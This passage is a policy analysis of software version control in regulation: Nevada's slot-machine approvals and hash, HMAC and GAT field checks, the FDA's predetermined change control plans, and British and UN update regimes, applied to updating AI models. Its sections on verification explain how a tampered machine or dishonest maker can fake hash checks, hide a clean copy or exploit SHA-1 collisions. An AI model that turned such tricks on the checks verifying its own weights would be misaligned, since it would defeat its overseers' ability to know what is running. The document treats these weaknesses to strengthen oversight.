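Nevada's emergency rule would work well in this case. The developer would call the regulator, describe the filter, get an approval number and switch the filter on, perhaps within a day. Testers would examine it afterwards. The filter does one thing, so the regulator could easily check that the developer hadn't included other changes.

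Nevada lets manufacturers swap in components it has already approved, so they could presumably go back to an earlier approved version without asking. Applied to AI, the same rule would have let OpenAI withdraw its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o immediately, if the previous version had been approved and was still available. It would also have let Anthropic remove the two sentences from Claude Code's prompt.

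Retraining is much harder to fit into the emergency rule. If Tern's developer can stop the dangerous answers only by training the model further, the fix will alter weights that Tern also uses for everything else. The developer can't limit the change to the main problem, as Nevada requires, or even say with confidence what else it has changed. A regulator could allow a filter at once and require a full evaluation before approving the retrained model. That would work as long as the filter blocked the dangerous answers, but users who had found one phrase would probably look for another.

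Emergencies are also harder to define for AI models. A slot machine that pays the wrong amount has plainly malfunctioned. OpenAI thought GPT-4o's agreeableness was serious enough to reverse, but another developer might have called the same behaviour friendly. Almost any update to a chat model can be described as a safety improvement, because most updates change what the model refuses or how often it makes mistakes. If the regulator accepted that description every time, developers could release ordinary updates through the emergency route and have them tested later. Nevada guards against this by having the Chair decide each case. That may be manageable for slot machines, but it would be much harder with several AI companies asking every week.

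## Checking machines in use against the approved version

A version lock works only if someone can tell whether a machine on the casino floor still runs the program the state approved. A person with a key to the cabinet might have swapped a chip, or the casino might have missed a notice that the state had revoked a version. Field verification is the check that the software in use is the approved version, and gaming regulators do it mainly by comparing hashes.

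### Comparing hashes

Suppose a manufacturer wins approval for a pirate game. The check has four steps:

1. The independent laboratory tests the program and computes a hash of each file.
2. The regulator stores the hashes in a database, along with each program's name and whether its approval is still in force.
3. Months later, an inspector picks a machine in a casino and computes the hash of its program again.
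4. The inspector looks up the result. If it matches a current approval, the machine holds an exact copy of the approved program.

Nevada uses SHA-1 for these checks. It turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into the hash 2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12. Since a hash doesn't show how much a file has changed, an inspector couldn't tell from it whether someone had corrected a spelling mistake or installed a cheating program.

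Casinos can also look up a game's software with *Hash Verifier*, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's program for licensees, which hashes a copy of the software and reports its approval status. The Board tries to update the program's database every week, so a version revoked on Monday might still appear as approved for several days.

A matching hash shows that a machine is running the approved version, but not that anyone tested that version properly. In 2018 the laboratory Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) agreed to pay Nevada $150,000 over a system that analysed casino revenue. The state's complaint alleged that GLI had certified the system without testing it independently and had helped the developer improve it (Roedel, 2018). Exact copies of that system would have passed a hash check in every casino.

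### What Nevada requires of the machines

Nevada requires gaming machines to do much of the checking themselves. The rules are in Standard 1 of the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), which took its current form on 26 February. Some apply to "system games", in which a central server supports the machines on the casino floor.

| When the check happens | What it covers | What follows |
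|---|---|---|
| The machine powers up or resets, or someone opens its door | The machine's control programs, data and graphics | After a failure at power-up, nobody can play until an operator steps in |
| An inspector asks for it | Control programs, data and graphics, or both | The inspector compares the hashes with the approved ones |
| At least every 24 hours | Control programs on the server | The server blocks any invalid program and displays a notice |
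| A file passes from the server to a machine | Control programs, graphics and sound | The server checks the file before sending it, and the machine checks it before using it |

The automatic check runs before the machine loads the game, so an altered program should never start. The check must use a hash of at least 160 bits, the length of a SHA-1 hash. The maker must protect both the stored hash and the checking code from alteration. The machine must also search any rewritable storage for programs or data that don't belong there.

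When an inspector asks for a check, the machine must identify each program by the name the state approved it under. This rule would be useful for AI too, because DeepSeek kept the same name while its model changed ten times.

The rules for servers also require at least two people to take part before anyone can get administrator access. The server must log every addition, removal or alteration of a control program, with the time, the reason and the name of the person responsible, and keep the log for at least 90 days.

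One part of the server rules looks out of date. It lets makers protect the server's stored hashes with an encryption key of only 512 bits. That is too short for RSA, a widely used encryption method, because researchers broke an RSA key of that length in 1999.

A download must not interrupt a game or a player's session. Most changes to the software in play also require the machine to have been idle for 30 seconds with no credits on it. These rules prevent players from starting a game on one version and finishing it on another, as ChatGPT users could do with a conversation when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1.

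### Removing the storage or asking the machine

These automatic checks have an obvious weakness because the machine being checked carries them out. The older method avoids this by having an inspector take the machine out of service, switch it off, remove the storage medium and hash its contents on a separate device. Toms explains in *Empowering Regulators with GAT*, a white paper GLI published in 2023, that this process is slow, that handling can damage the medium, and that the machine may not restart properly.

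The Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) protocol, a set of rules for communication between a machine and an inspector's laptop, is a faster alternative. Nevada requires machines to support version 3.5 or later. The inspector connects the laptop by cable and requests a check. The machine then hashes its own files and sends back the results, which the inspector compares with the laboratory's. Because the machine does the calculation, the inspector can start the same check on the next machine while waiting.

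Toms raises the worry that a hacker could take over a machine and program it to return the right hash. GLI answers that the hashing function is part of the machine's software, which someone checked on a separate device before installing it. But that check only shows that the software was genuine when it arrived, while field verification is meant to show what the machine is running now. A hacker who changed the software after installation could have changed the hashing function too.

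Toms also suggests that regulators require an outside check whenever software leaves service, and notes that inspectors can do manual checks at any time. These checks are a better answer because an altered machine can't influence a separate device. They work only if inspectors remove the storage before the hacker puts the original program back. Toms calls GAT "a complement to, not a replacement for" traditional verification.

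GAT should be good at finding honest mistakes, because a casino that has forgotten to replace a revoked version has no reason to fake a hash. GAT is much weaker against someone who expects the check and has prepared for it. A regulator who asked Tern's developer to report a hash of the weights would have the same problem.

### What a fresh secret key adds

The SHA-1 hash of an approved program never changes. To pass a simple check, a cheating program only has to store those 40 characters and send them when asked. Nevada also requires machines to support HMAC SHA-1, which combines the file with a key:

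HMAC(key, file) = SHA-1(key B + SHA-1(key A + file))

Here A and B are two scrambled forms of the key, and the plus sign joins two pieces of data. The sentence about the fox and the dog gives de7c9b85b8b78aa6bc8a7a36f70a90701c9db4d9 when the key is the word "key". Any other key would give an unrelated code. If the inspector picks a new key for each check and keeps it secret until the check, an answer stored from the last inspection will not match.

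The inspector also needs to know the correct result, which can't be looked up in a database of ordinary hashes. Someone must run the same calculation on a genuine copy of the program, either during the inspection or beforehand with a list of keys. This year the Board stopped requiring manufacturers to submit their software, so it would presumably need the laboratory's help. The standard doesn't specify who chooses the key or require a new one each time.

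Saskatchewan's rules are clearer about who chooses the key. The *Integrity Certification Requirements* (2005) of SLGA, the province's liquor and gaming authority, apply where a central system checks slot machines. Whoever requests the check must supply a "seed", which does the same job as a key, at the time of the request. But the seed and the answer can each be as short as 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 possible seeds. A cheat could work out every answer in advance and store them in 131 kilobytes. This would be impossible with a 160-bit key, because the number of possible keys has 49 digits.

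Even a long, fresh key doesn't stop a cheat who has players use an altered program while keeping a clean copy of the approved one hidden on the machine. When the inspector sends a key, the machine hashes the clean copy with it and returns the correct answer. The check shows only that the machine contains the approved program, not that it is running it.

This trick is harder under Nevada's search for programs that don't belong on the machine and Saskatchewan's rule that the hash must cover blank and unused space, where a copy might be hidden. But an altered machine could skip the search and fake the blank space, which usually contains one repeated value. To rule the trick out, the inspector needs either a separate device that reads the storage or checking code on a chip that the altered program can't bypass or rewrite.

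### Different programs with the same hash

SHA-1 is also vulnerable to collisions, meaning that someone can make two different files with the same hash. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two such PDF files. By 2020 other researchers could produce collisions between files that began completely differently.

The risk from SHA-1 collisions in a casino depends on who is cheating. An attacker has to design both files to make a collision, but a thief who wants to replace an approved game can design only the replacement, because the approved file already exists. Finding a replacement with the same SHA-1 hash by trial and error would take about 2<sup>160</sup> attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

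A dishonest manufacturer can design two programs with the same SHA-1 hash, one harmless and one harmful. It could send the laboratory the harmless one and later install the other. An ordinary SHA-1 check would show a match in every casino, even if the inspector removed the storage. The laboratory might notice the odd block of data that a collision needs, but the manufacturer could hide it among a modern game's many pictures and sounds.

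HMAC with a new key would almost certainly expose the swap. A collision prepared in advance works only if SHA-1 reaches the crucial block in a particular internal state, and the new key changes that state. Regulators could also switch to SHA-256, which doesn't share SHA-1's known weakness.

### When an insider cheats

In the 1990s Ron Harris, an employee of Nevada's gambling regulator, the Gaming Control Board, secretly wrote a program for the laptops that its agents used to check slot machines in casinos. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, the program installed cheating code whenever an agent connected a laptop to a machine. The machine would then pay out a jackpot after a player bet a particular sequence of coins.

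Agents who presumably knew nothing about the scheme spread it as they inspected machines, so more inspections would have corrupted more machines. A separate checking device is safer than a self-check only if someone also checks the device. It would be safer still if the device could read from a machine but not write to it.

Harris was caught because of a different scheme, which involved no tampering. He had written a program that predicted the results of certain electronic games, including keno, a game like a lottery. In December 1994 he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. They then won $100,000 at keno in an Atlantic City casino. Police arrested McNeal there before the casino had paid, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology* gives the date of Harris's arrest as 15 January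 1995.

The slot scheme came out later. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex control board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who then ran the Board's laboratory, with uncovering it. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating in August 1996 and received a seven-year sentence. Prosecutors put the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, based on tax forms, and said that nobody knew the real total.

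A hash check using a device that hadn't been tampered with could have found the code Harris put into slot machines, but it couldn't have stopped him from predicting keno results. The keno machines were presumably running exactly the software the state had approved.

In the American Coin case, the owners of the machines cheated the players. The company ran 1,106 video poker and keno machines in Las Vegas bars and other businesses. Its programmer, Larry Volk, told the Board in 1989 that two of the three partners had ordered him to write programs that withheld some jackpots from players who bet the maximum. Burbank reports in *License To Steal* that the programs were in at least 500 machines and went undetected for more than three years. The Las Vegas Sun's *Accomplice in slaying of slot programmer gets 10* mentions an allegation of 300, so the number of rigged machines is uncertain. The Board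 estimated that the programs had blocked between $10 million and $20 million in jackpots.

Even a small number of random checks should have exposed this. If 500 of the 1,106 machines contained altered programs, an inspector who picked five at random had about a 95% chance of choosing at least one. If only 300 did, picking ten would have given about the same chance. Either inspectors rarely compared American Coin's programs with the approved ones, or their method couldn't detect the change.

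The partners lost their licences. The Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence* reports fines of $275,000 for one partner and $362,500 for each of the other two, $1 million in total. But prosecutors dropped the criminal case after a gunman murdered Volk in October 1990, because they could not prove it without him. Checking the software can show that a program has changed, but not who ordered the change.

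Nevada's present rules on logs and joint access would help with that, but not much in a case like this one. The logs need to go back only 90 days, and American Coin cheated for more than three years. The two-person rule guards against a single dishonest employee, but by Volk's account two of the owners were involved in the scheme. American Coin had also obtained a licence to manufacture machines, so the idea of a dishonest manufacturer who could exploit a SHA-1 collision isn't far-fetched.

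The Board later ordered tests of all 145,000 gaming machines in the state because of the case. At 20 minutes per machine, that would take one full-time inspector about 24 years, which helps explain the appeal of a protocol like GAT.

A tip also led Nevada's investigators to suspect a software engineer at GameTech, which supplied electronic bingo consoles. The Daily Racing Form reported that they suspected the engineer of planting a flaw in the code for 282 consoles at 16 casinos. The flaw allegedly let the engineer play an almost unlimited number of cards in each game. If it was already in the code when GameTech submitted it for approval, the consoles' hashes would have matched the approved version at all 16 casinos.

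### What regulators find in practice

Ontario's gaming regulator, AGCO, fined Great Canadian Entertainment C$120,000 after reviewing 40 instances of revoked or unapproved software at four casinos. The software ran bill validators, the parts of a gaming machine that accept banknotes and check that they are genuine. The casinos had installed it between 20 February and 15 March 2025, more than a year before the fine. Dawson reported the fine on 1 July 2026 in *Great Canadian Entertainment hit with C$120,000 fine in Ontario*.

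The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board imposed a $7,500 fine for revoked software in 11 slot machines at one casino, or about $680 per machine. SoloAzar's *Pennsylvania* (January 2025) identifies the casino as Live! Casino Pittsburgh. In the same round of penalties, the online operator BetMGM was fined $260,905 for 152 instances in which someone who had asked to be barred from gambling was able to play. That is about $1,700 per instance, so the regulator seems to have treated the revoked software as the less serious failure.

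A machine's own checks can miss revoked software. At startup, the machine compares its program with a hash stored inside it. The program hasn't changed, so it passes, even though the state has withdrawn its approval. To catch this, someone has to compare the program with an up-to-date list of approved versions.

These cases don't show how common unapproved software is. AGCO's announcement gives the 40 instances but not the number of machines its staff examined. Nevada's technical standard describes how machines must check themselves but doesn't require inspectors to visit a set number of them. Without such figures, a small number of fines could mean that casinos rarely break the rules or that inspectors don't check many machines.

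The right number of inspections also depends on the kind of cheating. Random checks would quickly find a fraud on the scale of American Coin's. But if someone altered just five of Nevada's 145,000 machines, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. It makes more sense to choose machines for a reason, such as an unusual pattern of payouts. Toms recommends GAT checks after a casino moves a machine and when someone wins a jackpot. Checking at a jackpot catches the cheat while they are collecting the money, provided the jackpot is large enough for the casino to run the check.

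## Approving changes in advance: the FDA's change control plans

The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, whereas Nevada's regulators approve a modification afterwards. To get this advance approval, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and the results each one must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it without seeking further approval.

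A PCCP covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission to the FDA. In the most familiar kind of submission, a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA). A PCCP can accompany any of these submissions.

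Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change needs a new submission. A 510(k) device needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter, because the effect doesn't have to be significant. Everything else is routine, and the manufacturer simply documents it. For a hospital monitor, the three cases might look like this:

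| Change | Example | What the manufacturer does before release |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu | Documents the change in its own records |
| Covered by a PCCP | Retraining the model to reduce false alarms, as the plan describes | Follows the plan's methods, meets its targets and documents the result |
| Needs a new submission | Claiming that the monitor can predict an emergency before it begins | Gets the FDA's authorisation |

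PCCPs are optional. In a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials told manufacturers that they could continue to submit each significant change separately.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in an April 2019 discussion paper. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* groups the proposal with an FDA pilot that vetted software developers instead of individual products. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

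Under section 515C, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement (an application to change an approved device) for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

The law covers every kind of device, not only those with AI. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (August 2024) proposed a general policy, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing it among the agency's priorities for 2026.

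For AI, the main document is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the FDA issued on 4 December 2024 after a draft in April 2023. It is guidance, so manufacturers can satisfy the law in other ways. Healthcare Dive described it as largely consistent with the draft, with a new section on version control. The FDA also widened the wording from machine learning to AI in general.

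The FDA reissued the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, apparently with little change. The agency's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* classes the reissue as Level 2 guidance, a category for existing practices and minor changes in interpretation or policy. A plan still has the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the reissue's decision chart and six scenarios, which are on the same pages as in the December version.

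### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind to improve its performance, or to make the device work with images from another make of camera. It might also plan a version for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

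The plan can't change a device's intended use, and it normally shouldn't change the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions the device is for. However, the FDA may accept certain changes to the indications, such as naming an additional device that works with the product (FDA Law Blog, 2025).

The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The manufacturer divides new data into a set for training, a set for choosing among a few trained versions (tuning) and a set for the final test. The model's developers must not have access to the test set, which should generally come from different hospitals than the other two sets. Otherwise a model could score well by learning the quirks of one hospital's scanner. The manufacturer must also justify its reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer for each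 patient. If doctors decide it, the FDA asks how many there are, what qualifications they have and how they settle disagreements.

The protocol then covers retraining. The manufacturer identifies the parts of the model that may change and says what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs that the patient population has changed. If the manufacturer plans to alter the model's architecture, it must explain why.

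For the performance tests, the manufacturer chooses its measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the previous version, and checks that features outside the planned change still meet their specifications. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and must not release the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

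The last part of the protocol describes how the manufacturer will install the update, what it will tell users, how it will watch for harm and when it will go back to an earlier version. Among other things, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun past patients' data through the new model, and whether it will tell anyone if the results differ in medically important ways.

In the third part of the plan, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays plans to retrain the model and to support more X-ray machines. Each change might be acceptable on its own, but the retrained model could do badly on images from the newly supported machines.

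### Using the decision chart

Under the FDA's decision chart, the manufacturer first checks whether the Description of Modifications includes the change. If it does, the manufacturer then checks whether it has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance targets. If so, it documents the change and releases it. If either check fails, it uses the ordinary rules to decide whether the change needs a new submission. A change that was in the plan but didn't follow the protocol would probably need one, since plans contain only changes that would otherwise have required a new submission.

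The guidance gives the example of an intensive care monitor whose software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's change control plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the monitor's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must not be worse than the original device's by more than an acceptable amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

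The FDA leaves the numbers in this example blank. Suppose the original monitor detected exactly 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the new version must detect at least 88%. In a test on 2,000 emergencies, it detects 1,790, or 89.5%. Because that figure is partly due to chance, the manufacturer calculates a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 88.2% to 90.8%. The whole interval is above 88%, so the new version passes. If the test had included only 400 emergencies, the interval around 89.5% would have run from about 86.5% to 92.5%, and the new version would have failed. The method therefore gives manufacturers a reason to run large tests.

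If false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases the new version. This version misses about 10 more emergencies in every 2,000 but raises fewer false alarms, a trade-off the FDA accepted when it authorised the plan.

In another version of the example, retraining leaves the sensitivity and the false alarm rate unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's indications, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. This case closely resembles Gerke and colleagues' example of alarms so early that staff might stop trusting them.

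The FDA's answer only partly addresses their worry, because it concerns a manufacturer that wants to make a new claim. An update might reduce false alarms as planned but also make the device sound the alarm earlier, even if the manufacturer doesn't advertise the difference. The staff would face the same early alarms, and the FDA gives no example of such a case.

Other examples show the limits of these plans. Under its plan, the manufacturer of a tool for examining skin lesions can add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves. A ventilator company retrains its model as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the plan included the retraining.

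### Automatic updates, local versions and labels

The FDA will consider plans that let software install updates without a human decision, which it calls continuous learning. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change. In principle, a plan could allow something like Cursor's five-hour cycle, but every version would need to pass the plan's tests on data that the developers hadn't seen.

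Most authorised AI devices still use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). For these devices, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer replace one locked version with another.

Updates can also differ from site to site. In the ventilator example, the plan allows the manufacturer to adapt the model to particular hospitals, so two hospitals could have different models under the same product name. The FDA says labels should describe the version a user has, including any site-specific changes.

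Labels should also disclose that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. After an update, they should summarise the device's current performance and the data behind the change. They shouldn't mention planned changes before they are made, because users might think the device already includes them. A new version may also need a new unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes it from earlier versions. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

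### Departing from the plan

The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. The device is then generally considered "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal categories of product that are unlawful to ship across state lines. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizing devices or seeking an injunction. A manufacturer can decide not to make a planned change, or submit the change to the FDA separately, without deviating from the plan.

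Changing the plan itself normally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark to release an update that narrowly fails. The FDA also authorises the plan for a specific version of the device. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must have the plan authorised again for the changed device.

### Comparing new devices with the version the FDA cleared

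Updates made without FDA review could complicate the 510(k) route, because a manufacturer may want to compare its new device with an older one that has changed since the FDA reviewed it. Section 515C requires the manufacturer to use the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan.

Suppose the FDA clears a tool that finds 90% of melanomas, with a plan that allows updates to lower that rate by up to 2 percentage points, and an update lowers it to 88.5%. The rule requires a competitor to compare its own tool with the original version, which found 90%. If the competitor could use the updated version instead, and the FDA accepted another loss of 2 points, the new tool could reach the market at 86.5%.

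The rule is less helpful when updates improve a device. If updates raise the first tool from 90% to 95%, the competitor still only has to show that its tool is equivalent to the 90% version.

An updated version can become the basis for comparison after the FDA clears it in a later submission. In that review, the FDA looks at the device's current characteristics and performance but does not intend to re-examine whether each update made under the plan was adequate.

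### Plans the FDA has authorised

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had PCCPs. Fifteen of these were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28. The final guidance came out only in December that year, so most manufacturers presumably wrote their plans using the draft. These figures don't show how many updates manufacturers have released under the plans.

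One product that has changed under a plan is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised its plan as part of the original De Novo decision, DEN220040. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update:

- The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies).
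- No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.
- The manufacturer had to show, before release, that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

The overall targets stay the same across updates to Fibresolve, but results for subgroups are compared with those of the previous version. Accuracy for one group of patients could therefore fall a little with each update while the overall result still passed. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one, which would help to catch this.

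### Changes that nobody can name in advance

Change control plans depend on manufacturers being able to describe their changes in advance, but retraining often has effects that nobody planned. For example, an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o overly agreeable.

A defender of PCCPs could reply that a plan names the kind of change and the results required, but doesn't have to predict everything about the new model, such as its weights. If a manufacturer discovers an improvement it didn't plan for, it can make a new submission, which it would have had to do without a plan.

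This reply is convincing for a device with one narrow job. The intensive care monitor either sounds an alarm or doesn't, so a few measures cover most of what matters. For Tern, a plan might allow any retrained version that refuses at least 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests the developer hasn't seen. A version could meet that target and still give worse medical advice or make more arithmetic mistakes. The FDA expects a manufacturer to check every specification a change may affect, and for Tern that could be nearly all of them.

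Experience with medical devices doesn't yet show how well PCCPs would work for such models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported that, as of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. An FDA discussion paper on these devices, published this year, suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmark tests on modified devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

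### What tests can decide

A plan also depends on tests that can separate acceptable updates from bad ones. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes FDA guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require continuing evidence on several measures, including whether a model's predicted risks still match what happens to patients and how large the model's worst losses could be. It cites FDA documents from 2021 and 2023, but later FDA guidance doesn't set general pass marks either.

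Leaving the numbers open makes sense because a loss of two percentage points might be acceptable in software that ranks X-rays by urgency, but not in software that recommends ventilator settings. The FDA reviews the numbers in each plan before authorising it, but outsiders can judge them only if the manufacturer's public summary includes them.

A more serious problem is that good test scores may not mean better care. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports these counts for devices authorised up to December 2025. So when an update improves sensitivity by two points, usually nobody has tested whether such a gain helps patients. PCCPs don't create this problem, because the original devices have it too. A plan can also include tests with users. The FDA asks manufacturers whether tests on stored data are enough, or whether the risk would only appear when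 someone uses the device.

Tests can also miss harm to particular groups. The FDA asks manufacturers to use test data that represent the patients who will use the device, but public summaries often don't show whether they did. For the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 73 summaries reported patients' sex and 26 reported race or ethnicity.

Developers of chat models often use one language model to grade another's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that the PCCP guidance sets no standard for these "judges". If a manufacturer used the same judge to choose an update and to test it, a flaw in the judge could affect both the choice and the test. The article proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selected. It acknowledges that this proposal needs testing and that 19 of its 66 references are preprints.

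### Relying on the manufacturer

PCCPs have no equivalent of Nevada's independent laboratories. The manufacturer retrains the model, runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the results in its own records. The FDA might not look at those results unless it inspects the company or something goes wrong. Allowing manufacturers to repeat some failed tests is a particular weakness, because a manufacturer that wants to release an update also decides whether the failure had an innocent cause.

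The FDA has ways to keep unreliable companies out. It must refuse a plan for a PMA device if the company's manufacturing controls violate quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance if such failures could seriously endanger health. Manufacturers must keep their records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years, so inspectors can check old decisions. The FDA already relies on manufacturers to some extent, since it normally bases its original decision on tests they ran or paid for. With a PCCP, though, nobody at the agency reads the test results for a new version before patients are exposed to it.

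Japan keeps its regulator better informed than the United States does. A 2019 amendment to Japan's law on medicines and medical devices, in force since September 2020, created a scheme called Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice (IDATEN). As in the United States, the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes and the regulator reviews it. The manufacturer must then notify the regulator before making a planned change, but it doesn't have to apply for approval again. The European Union also exempts certain planned changes from a new assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. Under Japan's scheme, manufacturers have to do some paperwork for each notice, but the regulator gets a record of which planned changes are about to reach patients. An AI regulator could ask for the same notice, along with the test results and a hash of the new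 weights, and would then know which version was supposed to be running.

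## Approving the developer's process for making updates

The FDA's change control plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. Under process approval, the regulator approves how the developer sorts changes by risk, tests them and releases them, rather than a list of changes. The developer can then release many updates without outside review and sends out only the riskier ones to be reviewed.

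### Major and minor updates in Britain

Britain's Gambling Commission regulates online casino games in roughly this way. Its *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) lets a British company change an online game without anyone's approval, as long as the change doesn't affect the game's fairness. Nevada, by contrast, approves each modification to a slot machine.

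A new game must first go to a test house, an independent laboratory that the Commission has approved. The test house verifies the mathematics, analyses the source code and plays the game. The company sends the results to the Commission before releasing the game.

After that, the company sorts its updates into two classes. A major update is any software change that may affect fairness, and a test house must retest the game before the company releases the update. Major updates include changes to the random number generator, to the way the game turns random numbers into symbols or cards, and to the game rules. The Commission uses "game rules" to mean the underlying mathematics, "including how the rules are processed by the software". Every other update is minor, and the company can rely on its own tests.

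The Gambling Commission gives examples of both:

| Update | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the game's lists of symbols so that it runs faster | Major | The software now applies the same rules in a different way |
| Correcting the winnings in a rarely seen bonus round | Major | The original release had the rule wrong |
| Converting sound files so that they play on a newer version of Apple's mobile software | Minor | Only the sound files change |
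| Changing the colour of a character's hat because the rights to the design are expiring | Minor | Only the picture changes |
| Fixing several display faults at once | Minor, but close to the line | The faults don't mislead players or affect payouts |

The speed fix is the hardest of these cases because the programmer didn't mean to change the game. Suppose a reel has 50 positions and the jackpot symbol is in the last one. A programmer rewrites the list of positions in a faster form, but by mistake the new code reads only the first 49. The game runs faster and its published rules are the same, but nobody can win the jackpot. The Commission's definition depends on which part of the software changed, so it covers this update without the company having to predict the effect.

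Tern's lower-precision copy is a speed fix of the same kind. By the Commission's reasoning, it would be a major update, and so would the new system prompt and the retrained checkpoint. An AI regulator that copied the British definition would therefore come close to imposing a version lock, unless it allowed a shorter test for some major updates.

The Commission already allows something similar for shared software. When a company updates a random number generator or a gaming platform that serves hundreds of games, it may test a representative sample of the games instead of all of them. The company agrees on the sample with a test house, and the sample includes every type and generation of game. A developer whose model runs inside hundreds of products could likewise test an update on a sample of those products.

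British companies classify their own updates, though the Commission expects them to consult the test house when in doubt. The Commission requires an annual audit by an approved test house. The auditor takes a random sample of the year's updates and checks whether the company classified each one correctly. It also examines the company's procedures for development, testing and release, and its live monitoring of each game's RTP.

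A responsible person at the company must countersign the results. The company may correct faults that the auditor finds, but the report to the Commission must still include them. A company that doesn't follow the Commission's good practice guidelines loses the right to do its own testing and has to use a test house instead.

The audit comes late, however. It covers 12 months, and the report is due four weeks after that period ends. If a company misclassified an update on the first day, the Commission might not find out for almost 13 months.

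### Certified update systems for vehicles

Car makers now update the software in vehicles they have already sold, sometimes in parts as important as the steering. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for these updates. It builds on type approval, in which an authority tests an example of a vehicle and then lets the maker sell others of the same type.

The maker must first obtain a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the set of procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the maker must determine and record whether the change affects any system covered by type approval, and whether it adds to or alters the functions the vehicle had when the authority approved it. If the update affects the approval, the maker must go to the authority, which can extend the approval or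 ask for more tests. The maker can release other updates without going to the authority.

As in Britain, the maker classifies its own updates and someone else checks a sample. The regulation requires the authority to review the maker's decisions periodically, especially decisions not to report an update.

The regulation also links software to approval through an identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the vehicle's diagnostic port. The maker keeps a register of the software versions under each RXSWIN, along with data to verify that the files are genuine.

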